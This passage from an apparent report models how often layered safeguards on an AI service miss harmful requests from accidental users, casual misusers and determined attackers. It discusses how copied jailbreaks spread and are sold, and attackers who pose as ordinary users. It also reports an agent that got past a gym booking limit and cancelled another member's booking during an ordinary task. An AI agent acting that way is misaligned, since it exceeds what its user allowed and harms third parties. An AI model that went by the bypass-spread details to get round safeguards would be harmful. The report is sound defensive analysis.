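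Multiplying the average number of tries, success rate and harm per success causes another error when these factors rise and fall together. Suppose half the attackers make 20 tries each, succeed 30% of the time and do 100 units of harm per success, while the other half make 180 tries each, succeed 90% of the time and do 1,900 units. The averages across attackers are 100 tries, 60% and 1,000 units, and their product is 60,000 units per attacker. The true average is 154,200, because the most persistent attackers are also the most successful and the most harmful. Multiplying the miss rates of coupled layers is the same mistake. Calculating each group's total harm separately and adding the totals would avoid it.

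The US Department of Homeland Security had this problem with a similar formula, which estimated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. These correspond roughly to the number of tries, the joint miss rate and the harm per success. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) pointed out that the three factors depend on one another when the adversary is intelligent. The review added that an analyst can, in principle, estimate each factor conditional on the others and still multiply them. A product can't so easily represent feedback, such as attackers switching targets because a defence has improved.

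### A safety case based on attackers' time

Published models of AI misuse have a similar structure but treat safeguards differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a set threshold. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each claim.

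The model includes only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Under this report's definitions of threat populations, someone who spends weeks getting round safeguards is a determined attacker, however little they know about the harmful subject.

The model estimates annual risk as:

annual risk = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

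Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is a novice's chance of success after spending time t. The developer calculates this risk with its AI assistant available and subtracts the risk that would exist without it. Threat experts supply a, D and f(t), and the developer's tests help to estimate p(t).

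Safeguards reduce risk by adding time. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need for each number of answers. If r requests would take a novice r/Q days without safeguards, where Q is the number of requests per day, and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, the chance of success changes as follows:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

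Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and each attempt needs answers to 40 requests, which takes 20 days at two requests a day. If half the novices would spend 20 days, and 5% of those who finish succeed, there are 0.25 successes a year. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only a tenth of novices would spend 80 days, the figure falls to 0.05. If 0.02 successes a year would have happened without the assistant, the risk due to the assistant falls from 0.23 to 0.03. But if 40% of novices would persist for 80 days, there would still be 0.2 successes a year in total. The estimate therefore depends on the novices' patience as well as the strength of the safeguards.

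Clymer and colleagues need no dependence assumption for most of the layers, because the red team attacks the refusal training and the classifiers together and any shared blind spots can show up in the measured times. Account bans are an exception. In the main test, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account. Adding the two times assumes that a ban takes about the same time to overcome whichever evasion method led to it. Someone who had bought several accounts in advance would lose less time than the sum suggests.

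Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent of one another. This assumption greatly affects how harm is spread over time, though not the expected harm. If 100 attempts a year each have a 1% chance of success, the average is one success a year whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, about 37% of years have no successes. If they all succeed or fail together, 99% of years have no successes and 1% have 100. A shared jailbreak could produce something like the second pattern.

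Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any harmful request, and every safeguard fails at once. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month has time to restrict access. Risk rises this slowly because they assume that novices need a long time to do large-scale harm. They leave open how to handle harm that takes only a few requests, as accidental harm usually does.

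Their safety case covers a narrow class of harm, and one of its claims is that the assistant can raise this risk above the threshold only by helping novices. Experts would have to support that claim with tests of what the model can do. Even if the claim is correct, the company needs a separate estimate for the person asking about painkillers, and another for any group with more than $30,000 that wants to cause a different kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think such a model is generally better than none.

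### Nine models of cyber misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover a much wider range of attackers. They built nine separate scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs, who send phishing emails, to the most capable state organisations, which conduct espionage. In each scenario, expected annual damage is:

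attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

This closely resembles the combined formula above, except that the chance of success is for the whole cyberattack, not for getting an answer from the AI. Murray and colleagues split each attack into up to 14 types of step, all of which must succeed. They ask experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, then multiply these chances. The steps need not be independent, as long as the experts account for the dependence in their answers. The experts also make their estimates for a given level of AI capability, which accounts for some of the tendency of several steps to become easier together.

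Where attackers can use either of two techniques for a step, the model does assume independence:

chance that at least one works = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

If an attacker has two independent techniques that each work 30% of the time, at least one works 51% of the time. The true figure could be as low as 30%, if both work in the same cases, or as high as 60%, if they never both work. Coupling between the attacker's alternatives helps the defender, as it does between the layers of a cascade, so assuming independence doesn't give the lowest estimate.

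Murray and colleagues make no dependence assumption for the AI's own safeguards because they assume attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so in effect every attacker gets past every layer. Their reason is that determined people could still jailbreak leading models in 2025. The assumption may now be too pessimistic for some services, since FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found two commercial models that resisted attacks.

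Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor would have to be set separately for each kind of attacker, because those who get past safeguards may also be the ones who can do most with the answers. Estimating it for a stack would again raise the question of how the layers' misses overlap. The factor should apply only to the damage that the AI adds. If attackers would do $10 million of damage without AI and $25 million with it, a 20% chance of access gives expected damage of $13 million. Multiplying the whole $25 million by 20% gives $5 million, which is less than the damage they would do without AI.

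In the survey by Murray and colleagues, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one ransomware scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Language models' estimates for the same scenario were on average within 6% of the experts' for probabilities, but as much as 70% lower for quantities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The weights in a combined estimate are probably less certain than the miss rates, because they depend mainly on these quantities.

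### Whether attackers can have probabilities at all

The number of attackers, tries and attack types all depend on what people decide to do, and security researchers disagree about whether a defender can usefully assign probabilities to those decisions. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a defender can, because the system's owner doesn't know when the next new kind of attack will come or whether it will work. The sequence of attacks is therefore random to the owner, even though attackers act deliberately. Attackers are uncertain too, because they don't know the system's weaknesses.

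For one-off events, probability has to mean strength of belief, not long-run frequency. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some beliefs have much better support than others. They think analysts may be able to predict vandalism by large crowds because there is plenty of data on it, as there often is for elections and shopping. A single attack by a hostile government offers almost no data to extrapolate from. Casual misusers are closer to the crowds of vandals, and determined attackers are spread across the whole range between the two examples.

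They also answer the objection that the numbers would be inaccurate. Predictions of hardware reliability are often educated guesses too, but engineers can still use them to show that one design is better than another across a wide range of values. Writing the numbers down lets other people check the argument. Someone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" without giving numbers is also judging likelihood, but in a way that is harder to examine.

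Brown and Cox object that the defender's estimate may change the attackers' behaviour. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will be prepared for them and the bottom two because they are unlikely to succeed, and chooses the one in the middle. The top two then have no chance of happening. In another example, the attacker isn't sure what will work and chooses the attack ranked most likely to succeed in the defender's analysis, so even a random ranking would turn out to be correct. A company that published its stack's miss rates by subject could affect attackers either way.

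An attacker's patience affects both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, which the formula treats as separate factors. Brown and Cox describe someone who attacks only when the chance of success that day is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, so they make fewer attempts than an impatient one and usually succeed. For an AI service, a patient attacker might wait for a new jailbreak to become public. A joint miss rate measured on impatient attackers would then be too low for patient ones, even though both attack the same layers.

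Past data can mislead even when attackers know nothing about the analysis. In an invented record from Brown and Cox, attackers used method A 1,100 times and succeeded 46% of the time, and used method B 1,011 times and succeeded 11% of the time. The defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But some of the attackers are elite and others ordinary:

| Attackers | Success with method A | Success with method B |
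|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works better for both groups. Method A looked more dangerous only because elite attackers had mostly used it. If the improved defences made everyone switch to B, the success rate would roughly double in each group, and the overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%. Separating determined attackers from everyone else would not reveal this, because both groups are determined. In their reply to another group of analysts, Brown and Cox use the same example to argue that asking experts to imagine what attackers know may be worse than useless when the attackers know more than the experts do.

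Official reviewers have mostly sided with the critics on terrorism. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees, which assign a probability to each branch of a sequence of events, are not enough by themselves to model terrorists. The National Research Council later found the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art, because the department had extensive data and had checked the models against it. But it found none of the terrorism methods it examined adequate for supporting decisions. It recommended replacing fixed attack probabilities with methods such as game theory, or with estimates updated on new evidence about the attackers.

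The two sides are closer than they seem. Littlewood and Strigini don't expect precise predictions of how many attacks will get through, and Brown and Cox still use probabilities, though a set of them instead of a single one. They disagree mainly about whether a single best estimate can safely guide a decision, which depends on whether the people it describes will react to the analysis. People asking about painkillers don't choose their questions according to a company's risk analysis, so a fixed weight based on past traffic suits them. A fixed weight is much harder to defend for determined attackers, who may adapt to it.

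### When nobody knows the weights

The simplest response is to calculate the total for a range of weights. This is easier with numbers of requests than with shares, because raising one share means lowering another. In the example service, suppose determined attackers send between 50 and 5,000 harmful requests a year, and each success does between 100 and 10,000 units of harm. With independence for accidental sources and worst-case dependence for the others, the total is:

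6,775 + 0.6 × determined requests × harm per success

The lowest value is about 9,800 units and the highest about 30 million, a 3,000-fold range. Assuming the worst case for accidental sources too adds 16,200 units, which multiplies the lowest estimate by 2.7 but raises the highest by only about 0.05%. Unless the range can be narrowed further, measuring how layers overlap on accidental requests will do little to improve an estimate of total harm, though it is still useful for estimating accidental harm by itself.

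A wide range doesn't always prevent a decision. Brown and Cox point out that more information is worth nothing if it can't change what the defender does. In their example, two attack plans have a 30% and a 60% chance of success. Both sides know these chances, but the weights are still uncertain because attackers might choose the first plan with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which plans they can investigate beforehand. If they can investigate both, there is also a 28% chance that they find both would fail and use neither. The defender doesn't need to know which of these possibilities is true if one defence works well for all of them.

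A more cautious approach is to use the worst weights within the range. The total is a weighted sum, so it is highest when as many requests as possible come from the population with the most harm per request. For the example service, an analyst might be confident that accidental sources send at least 80% of harmful requests and determined attackers at most 0.5%. The worst mix is 80% accidental, 19.5% casual and 0.5% determined. With 1,000 units per determined success and worst-case dependence throughout, the total is 3.03 units per request, compared with 0.323 for the original weights.

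The result depends almost entirely on the 0.5% limit. Without it, the worst mix consists only of determined attackers, and the estimate is 600 units per request, which is too high for any plausible service. The limit therefore needs supporting evidence, such as misuse confirmed by offline monitoring, with a generous allowance for what the monitors miss.

Brown and Cox's method for choosing a defence shows how much the upper end of a range can decide. If the company can run only layer A or only layer B, and determined attackers send between 50 and 5,000 of the million requests, the harm at 1,000 units per determined success is:

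| Determined requests | Harm with A only | Harm with B only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 68,000 | about 125,000 |
| 500 | about 428,000 | about 395,000 |
| 5,000 | about 4.0 million | about 3.1 million |

The method selects B because its worst result is lower, and it would do so even if the company thought 5,000 very unlikely. If the true number is 50, the company will have accepted nearly twice as much harm as necessary. All the extra harm will come from accidental requests, the only ones that B misses more often than A. Accepting that harm may be sensible to protect against a disaster, but the company should know that it is making this tradeoff.

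A company can also report the populations separately instead of adding them up. The National Research Council concluded that no single meaningful indicator could combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters, and that the Department of Homeland Security should compare them instead. Accidental and deliberate harm from an AI service are hard to combine for the same reason. To produce the figure of 1,000 units, someone has to decide how many injuries from bad medical advice equal one successful malware attack, and readers can't see that decision from the total.

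The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes separate reporting in practice. The register covers 95 risks, including pandemics, floods and cyberattacks, and most appear as separate entries on a grid of likelihood and impact. The government estimates likelihood over five years for non-malicious risks but over two for malicious ones, because malicious threats can change much faster. A company could similarly let its estimates for determined attackers expire sooner than those for accidental sources.

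The different periods also make the likelihoods harder to compare, because two risks with the same likelihood score on the grid can have quite different annual chances. If the annual chance stays constant, a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, while the same chance over two years is about 5% a year.

Murray and colleagues likewise don't add their nine scenarios into a global total, because they would need many more scenarios to cover cyber risk as a whole. They also note that expected damage can conceal rare catastrophes, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. When the threat is determined attackers, that probability may be more useful than an average, because an average of 0.05 successes a year could mean one success every 20 years or 20 at once every 400 years.

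Separate figures for each population are enough to choose between two stacks if one stack is better for all of them. Otherwise, the company has to weigh one population against another. The National Research Council was more optimistic about combined analyses that compare ways of reducing risk than about those that try to measure all risk. At 1,000 units of harm per determined success, B is a better layer than A if determined attackers send more than about 335 of every million harmful requests. To choose between them, the company only has to know whether the number is above or below that threshold.

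## When one population starts to behave like another

Separate estimates for accidental sources, casual misusers and determined attackers are useful only while the three groups keep behaving differently. Those differences can shrink when a casual misuser copies a bypass that an expert found, an attacker words requests like an ordinary user's, or an AI agent working for an honest user keeps trying after a safeguard blocks it.

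### Copied bypasses

Littlewood and Strigini treat the first intrusion through a security hole differently from later ones. Discovering the hole takes time and skill, but intruders may then exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. The person who does harm with a hole may not be the one who found it. Clymer and colleagues expect some people with no harmful plans to find and share jailbreaks that novices then misuse.

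Let c be the joint miss rate for casual misusers and d the rate for determined attackers. If a share s of casual misusers copies a bypass and so gets the attackers' rate:

casual joint miss rate = (1 − s)c + sd

In the earlier example, c is 0.005 if layers A and B are independent on casual requests, and d is 0.6 under worst-case dependence. If 1% of casual misusers copy a bypass, the joint miss rate for casual misusers more than doubles, from 0.005 to about 0.011 (0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.6).

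| Share copying | A misses | B misses | Product of the two | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.107 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.065 |

A company that tracked each layer separately could easily overlook the change in the second row, because A's miss rate rises by less than a percentage point and B's by about half a point. The joint miss rate rises much faster because the copied requests get past both layers.

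Assuming worst-case dependence gives some protection here. The original miss rates give a worst case of 0.05 for casual misusers, and the true rate stays below that until about 7.6% of them copy a bypass. Beyond that point the old bound is too low, for the same reason it fails for determined attackers.

The rate of 0.6 could be too low or too high. It may be too low because it includes attackers' failed attempts, and people are more likely to share a bypass that works nearly every time. If copies always worked, 1% copying would raise the casual rate to 0.015. The 0.6 figure may be too high because resent prompts worked only about 20% of the time in Hughes and colleagues' tests. If copies did the same, 1% copying would raise the casual rate to 0.007.

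Copying a bypass also doesn't give a casual misuser the expert's other skills. In the example service, if 1% of casual misusers copy a bypass, those 199 people get about 600 harmful answers a year, twice as many as the determined attackers get. These answers would hardly affect the total harm of about 323,000 units if each did one unit of harm, but would add almost a fifth if each did 100.

### How bypasses spread

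The most detailed study of this spread, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% did so only once, which suggests that most were amateurs, but 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups of close variants. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger groups lasted 208 days and reached seven websites or forums. So s probably rises unevenly. It may stay near zero for months and then jump when one bypass becomes popular.

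Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. Some of those websites packaged a prompt with a model, so visitors didn't need to know how the bypass worked. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and their prompts took more than three months to appear elsewhere.

Criminals also sell bypasses. *Malla* (2024) documented malicious AI services built and sold for profit on underground forums. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one person posted a tutorial on a forum on 31 March and was advertising a commercial product based on it by 21 June.

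There is no good estimate of s for a current service. Grosse and Ebert found that very new and very long-term chatbot users tried jailbreaks more often than others. The new users have had little time to study the safeguards, so some are probably copying jailbreaks, but the survey doesn't show how many.

### Attackers who look like ordinary users

If a company treats apparent accidents more leniently, attackers have a reason to make their requests look accidental. Suppose the example service stops running layer B on requests that look accidental, because B refuses too many harmless questions. Attackers who imitate accidental requests then face only layer A. If A still misses 80% of what they send, their success rate rises to 80%, from at most 60% before.

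Wording alone is a poor basis for such a rule. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to some of the ordinary prompts people shared, so the two are hard to tell apart by meaning. Even a perfect reading of the text may not be enough for high-risk dual-use requests such as penetration testing, so Anthropic expects to block them on Fable 5 for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

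An attacker who imitates a harmless user may get a less useful answer. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures the remaining benefit as uplift, which is how much more a well-guarded strong model helps an attacker than a weak model that refuses nothing. It finds that attackers can get significant uplift from requests that appear innocuous, but only on tasks too hard for the weak model. A lenient rule is therefore safest for subjects where a weak, unguarded model could already give the same help, and this is a more reliable test than whether the sender seems honest.

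If the company runs the same layers on everyone, an attacker gains nothing when the analyst uses separate dependence assumptions for each population in a risk estimate. But attackers who imitate accidental users can still distort the estimate if the analyst sorts requests by how they look. In the example service, 1,800 of the 900,000 accidental requests get through if the layers are independent, and so do 300 of the determined attackers' 500. If all 500 look accidental, the measured joint miss rate for accidental requests rises only from 0.20% to 0.23%. The analyst would then count the attackers' 300 successes as 300 units of harm instead of 300,000.

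Account history, confirmed misuse and verified identity are harder to fake than a request's wording, so they are better evidence of which population the request came from. They are not proof, because people can buy or steal accounts.

### Agents that search on behalf of honest users

An accidental source normally asks once or twice, but an AI agent may attempt a task many times without its user knowing. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Aikido, an agent given an ordinary booking task got past a seven-day booking limit in 9 of 10 runs and cancelled another member's booking in 2. With ten runs, the true rate of cancellations could be from about 3% to 56%.

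The booking limit was a rule in the gym's system, not an AI safeguard in this report's stacks, but an agent that treats a block as an obstacle could respond to a safeguard in the same way. Under independence, layers A and B jointly miss 0.2% of accidental requests. If an agent made 50 attempts and each gave the layers a fresh chance to miss, the chance that at least one got through would be 9.5% under independence and 64% under worst-case dependence.

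These figures apply to an agent that varies its attempts at random. If the agent instead uses the reason for each block to choose its next action, it is searching for a way past the safeguards much as a determined attacker does, and the analyst can no longer safely rely on fixed miss rates. The analyst should classify the agent's requests by its behaviour, not the user's intentions.

Agents could also remove the delay that normally comes with copying. Thousands of users may run the same model with similar instructions, and their agents may all find the same gap without anyone publishing it.

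A company can control its own agents more easily than it can control people. It can make an agent stop and ask the user after it has been blocked a few times. With a limit of three attempts, the chance of getting through in the example falls to 0.6% under independence and 5.9% in the worst case. The limit has to apply to the whole task, because otherwise an agent could reset the count by starting a new session or handing the work to another agent.

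### What limits the damage

The harm from a copied bypass depends on how long it works. If it works for t days in a year and a share s of casual misusers use it during that time, their average joint miss rate for the year is:

c + (d − c) × s × t/365

Suppose 10% of casual misusers use a bypass while it works. If the company blocks it after one day, their average rate for the year stays close to 0.005. The average rises to 0.008 if blocking it takes 18 days, and to 0.044 if it takes 240 days. A delay of 240 days is plausible, since one of the most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues studied had been online for longer than that, though it may not have worked throughout. Several bypasses in one year would raise the average further.

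Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. A real fix can take longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a bypass. Anthropic suspended access for all users and by 30 June had trained a classifier against the technique. Although the fix took more than two weeks, ordinary users had access to the unpatched model for only about three days. Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, so the quick fix inconveniences honest users.

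A fix for one version of a bypass may not stop its variants. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a remedy in which the developer generates many variants of a few observed attacks and adapts its defences to all of them. Most of the defences improved as they received more examples.

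A company has to notice a bypass before it can block it. Copies of a bypass often resemble one another, so a sudden cluster of similar requests is a useful warning, even if no layer flagged any of them. The company has to search most of its traffic for these clusters, because a random 1% sample would include only about ten of the roughly 1,000 requests that the 199 copiers in the example service send in a year.

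In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that looks for new jailbreaks by their effects. It checks whether a suspicious part of a prompt also makes a model answer other questions it should refuse. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks. A regularly retrained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false alarm rate, but the monitor found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed. Because the monitor raises false alarms, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts.

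Bug bounties can help a company learn of a bypass before casual misusers do. Clymer and colleagues' developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. But reporting a bypass can be difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Both companies' bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require a confidentiality agreement that can last indefinitely, although Anthropic's newer cybersecurity programme doesn't require one. Some researchers publish their findings on X instead, which may let people copy a bypass before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Analysts could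 use those figures to estimate t.

All these measures may have less time to work than Clymer and colleagues' simulation suggests. Risk took three months to reach their threshold in the simulation, which assumed that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. If Littlewood and Strigini are right about intensive exploitation, a popular bypass would attract more attempts and risk would reach the threshold sooner.

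### An expiry date for the assumption

A layer's measured miss rate can go out of date even if nobody changes the layer. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreaks and ordinary requests from one month of 2023 and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They assumed attackers didn't adapt to the detector, so this increase came only from changes in the jailbreaks in circulation.

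Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, reduced its average miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails against completely new attacks, which are the most likely to cause a sudden rise in s.

An analyst could let the estimate for casual misusers expire after a month, since jailbreak prompts in 2023 took about three weeks to reach the websites that made them easy to use. The estimate should expire immediately if someone reports a working public bypass, or if Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak as both easy to obtain and easy to use. To renew the estimate, the company would test the full stack of safeguards against the bypasses then in circulation.

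### When the populations are separate enough

The casual rate doubles when s reaches c/(d − c), which is 0.84% in the example. If c were 0.0005, a tenth as high, a share of 0.08% would double it. When a stack performs better against ordinary misuse, fewer copied bypasses are enough to make the estimate wrong.

A company can check s by examining the requests that got past every layer. At an s of 1%, copied bypasses account for about 55% of casual misusers' joint misses, so they should be easy to find. If reviewers found no copies in a random sample of 20 such misses, they could be 95% confident that copies make up less than 14% of all such misses. With the example's values of c and d, that puts s below about 0.13%. The true limit is somewhat higher because reviewers might miss reworded copies and bypasses shared only in private.

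A separate estimate for casual misusers is reasonable as long as s stays well below the doubling point, the company can block a new bypass within days, and the estimate has not expired. If a working bypass is public and the company doesn't know how many people use it, the analyst should use the determined attackers' rate for casual misusers until the bypass is fixed.

Accidental sources are easier to keep separate when people type their own questions, because someone asking about painkillers has no reason to look for a way around the safeguard. The analyst still needs evidence other than the wording to show that these requests are accidental, and should estimate agents' requests separately unless the company limits their retries. Errors in the other direction matter less, because a determined attacker who behaves like a casual misuser succeeds less often than the estimate assumes.

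## One worst-case rule or separate rules: what each gets wrong

An assessor who knows each layer's miss rates has four ways to estimate how often the whole stack fails: assume independence for everybody, assume worst-case dependence for everybody, choose a separate assumption for each population, or measure joint misses and add a safety margin. The example service used earlier to weight the populations shows how much the estimates can differ. It receives a million harmful requests a year, and either of its two layers, A and B, can block a request.

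Under the separate rules, suppose the assessor assumes independence for accidental sources and worst-case dependence for everyone else. Under the measured rule, suppose the company runs both layers on test requests. Of 3,000 accidental requests, 12 get past both layers (0.4%), as do 12 of 1,000 casual requests (1.2%) and 165 of 300 attempts by hired attackers (55%). The 95% upper limits on these rates are about 0.65%, 1.9% and 60%. Past audits found 20% more joint misses than the tests had predicted, so the company raises each limit by a fifth, but never above the worst case.

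| Harmful answers a year | Accidental | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence for all | 1,800 | 498 | 240 | 2,538 |
| Worst case for all | 18,000 | 4,975 | 300 | 23,275 |
| Separate assumptions | 1,800 | 4,975 | 300 | 7,075 |
| Measured, plus margin | 7,000 | 2,300 | 300 | 9,600 |
| At the rates seen in the tests | 3,600 | 1,194 | 275 | 5,069 |

If the test rates are right, assuming independence gives half the true total, and assuming the worst case gives 4.6 times as much as the true total. Using separate assumptions gives a total that is 40% too high, which is closer because two errors partly cancel. The estimate is half the true figure for accidental sources and four times the true figure for casual misusers. The estimate for accidental sources is too low because it leaves out a small correlation (φ = 0.05) between the two layers' misses. When both layers miss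 so little, that is enough to double the joint miss rate.

### What each rule needs and where it errs

| Rule | Inputs | Evidence needed | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence for all | Each layer's miss rate | Proof that the misses don't overlap | Add weak or near-identical layers |
| Worst case for all | Each layer's miss rate and the stack's arrangement | Tests of each layer under realistic conditions | Tune the best layer to the test |
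| Separate assumptions | Miss rates and an assumption for each population | Proof of who sends the requests, and of any milder assumption | Label misusers as accidental sources |
| Measured, plus margin | Joint misses for each population | Tests of all the layers on the same requests | Leave hard requests out of the test |

The errors differ by population.

| Rule | Accidental | Casual | Determined |
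|---|---|---|---|
| Independence for all | Too low for similar layers, about right for some dissimilar ones | Usually too low | Too low, and far too low with rates from ordinary requests |
| Worst case for all | Too high, often several-fold | Too high for one try, but too low if people retry and the assessor counts one try | Close with rates from strong attacks, far too low with rates from ordinary requests |
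| Separate assumptions | Too low if the assessor wrongly assumes independence | Too low once a copied bypass spreads | Same as the worst-case rule |
| Measured, plus margin | Slightly too high, if the tests resemble real accidents | Slightly too high, until a copied bypass spreads | Reliable only for the attacks tested |

Assuming independence is the easiest rule to game, because every extra layer lowers the estimated miss rate. The blocklist in Yang's study missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. A company that ran seven near-copies of it could multiply the seven miss rates and claim to stop two thirds of those actions, although together the copies would stop barely more than one blocklist does.

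The separate assumptions depend on honest labels. If the example service labelled all its casual misusers as accidental sources, its estimate would fall from 7,075 harmful answers to about 2,960 without any change to the layers. Even the worst-case rule can be manipulated, because someone still has to decide whether a request for human review counts as a miss.

Two requirements in Srivastava's framework would make all four rules harder to game. First, the company must set the acceptable miss rate before testing, and it can claim success only if the upper confidence limit on the measured miss rate is no higher than that. Second, where the possible harm is severe, the evidence can't come only from the team that built or runs the system, and neither the evaluators nor the business owners may approve the release.

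### The case for a single worst-case rule

The worst-case rule is simple. For a blocking stack, the assessor needs only the best layer's miss rate and doesn't have to estimate correlations. Cascades need a different formula, so the assessor still has to know how the layers are arranged.

Its errors can also be much smaller than those from assuming independence, as they were for Yang's four AI judges.

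With a single worst-case rule, nobody has to classify users. This works if the company only wants to count harmful answers. Using the pooled miss rates, the worst case for the example service is 28,350 harmful answers, above the 23,275 obtained by separating the populations. It doesn't work for total harm. If a determined attacker's success does 1,000 times as much harm as anyone else's, the average harmful request would do about 1.5 units of harm if answered. Multiplying 28,350 by 1.5 gives about 42,500 units. But even if the layers were independent within each population, the true total would be about 242,000, nearly six times as much. The pooled estimate is too low because it doesn't account for determined attackers having both the highest miss rates and the most harmful successes.

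The claim that the worst-case rule works with little evidence is only partly right. Suppose a company must show that fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests get through two layers. If it can assume the layers are independent, it only has to show that each misses less than about 3.2%. For 95% confidence in both results together, that takes 115 tests of each layer without a miss, or 230 in all. Under the worst-case rule, one layer has to meet the 0.1% limit alone, which takes 2,995 tests without a miss at the same confidence. Running the whole stack on those 2,995 requests without a miss would show the same thing, and the stack is more likely than any single layer to achieve that. The worst-case rule therefore saves no testing compared with measuring the stack directly. It is most useful when nobody can run the layers together, perhaps because an outside supplier owns one of them.

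It can also use tests that would otherwise be wasted. Littlewood and colleagues imagine testers who run one channel of a two-channel safety system on 100 demands and the whole system on 50 others, and see no failures. Analysing these results separately gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3.0% for the channel and 5.8% for the system, even though the system can't be worse than the channel. A blocking stack would also have stopped all 100 requests that one of its layers caught, so the assessor can treat the results as 150 clean tests of the stack, which lowers its limit to about 2.0%.

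The best argument for a worst-case rule is that nobody can get a lower estimate by claiming that the layers are different. Srivastava lists separate code, data, vendors and failure causes as evidence of independence. A company could make a persuasive case on paper by offering two AI judges from different vendors, yet in Yang's data such pairs were no better than two judges from the same company. The rule would spare the assessor that argument, but the assessor would still have to check the miss rates.

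### What overstating the risk costs

Critics object that the rule gives a second layer no credit. In the example service, layer A alone lets through 18,000 accidental requests a year. Adding B reduces that to 3,600 at the tested rates, but the worst-case estimate stays at 18,000. A manager who relied on the estimate could cancel B and increase accidental harm fivefold.

One reply is that the estimate is an upper limit for approving a release, not a forecast for choosing layers. Another is that a second layer has value even under total overlap, because layers sometimes stop working. Suppose B misses everything that A misses when both are running, but A is switched off 1% of the time and B keeps running. Without B, the accidental miss rate would be 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100%, or 2.98%. With B, it would be 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or 2.08%. An assessor who applied the rule separately to normal operation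 and outages would credit B with preventing about 8,100 harmful answers a year. That number would be smaller if one fault could disable both layers.

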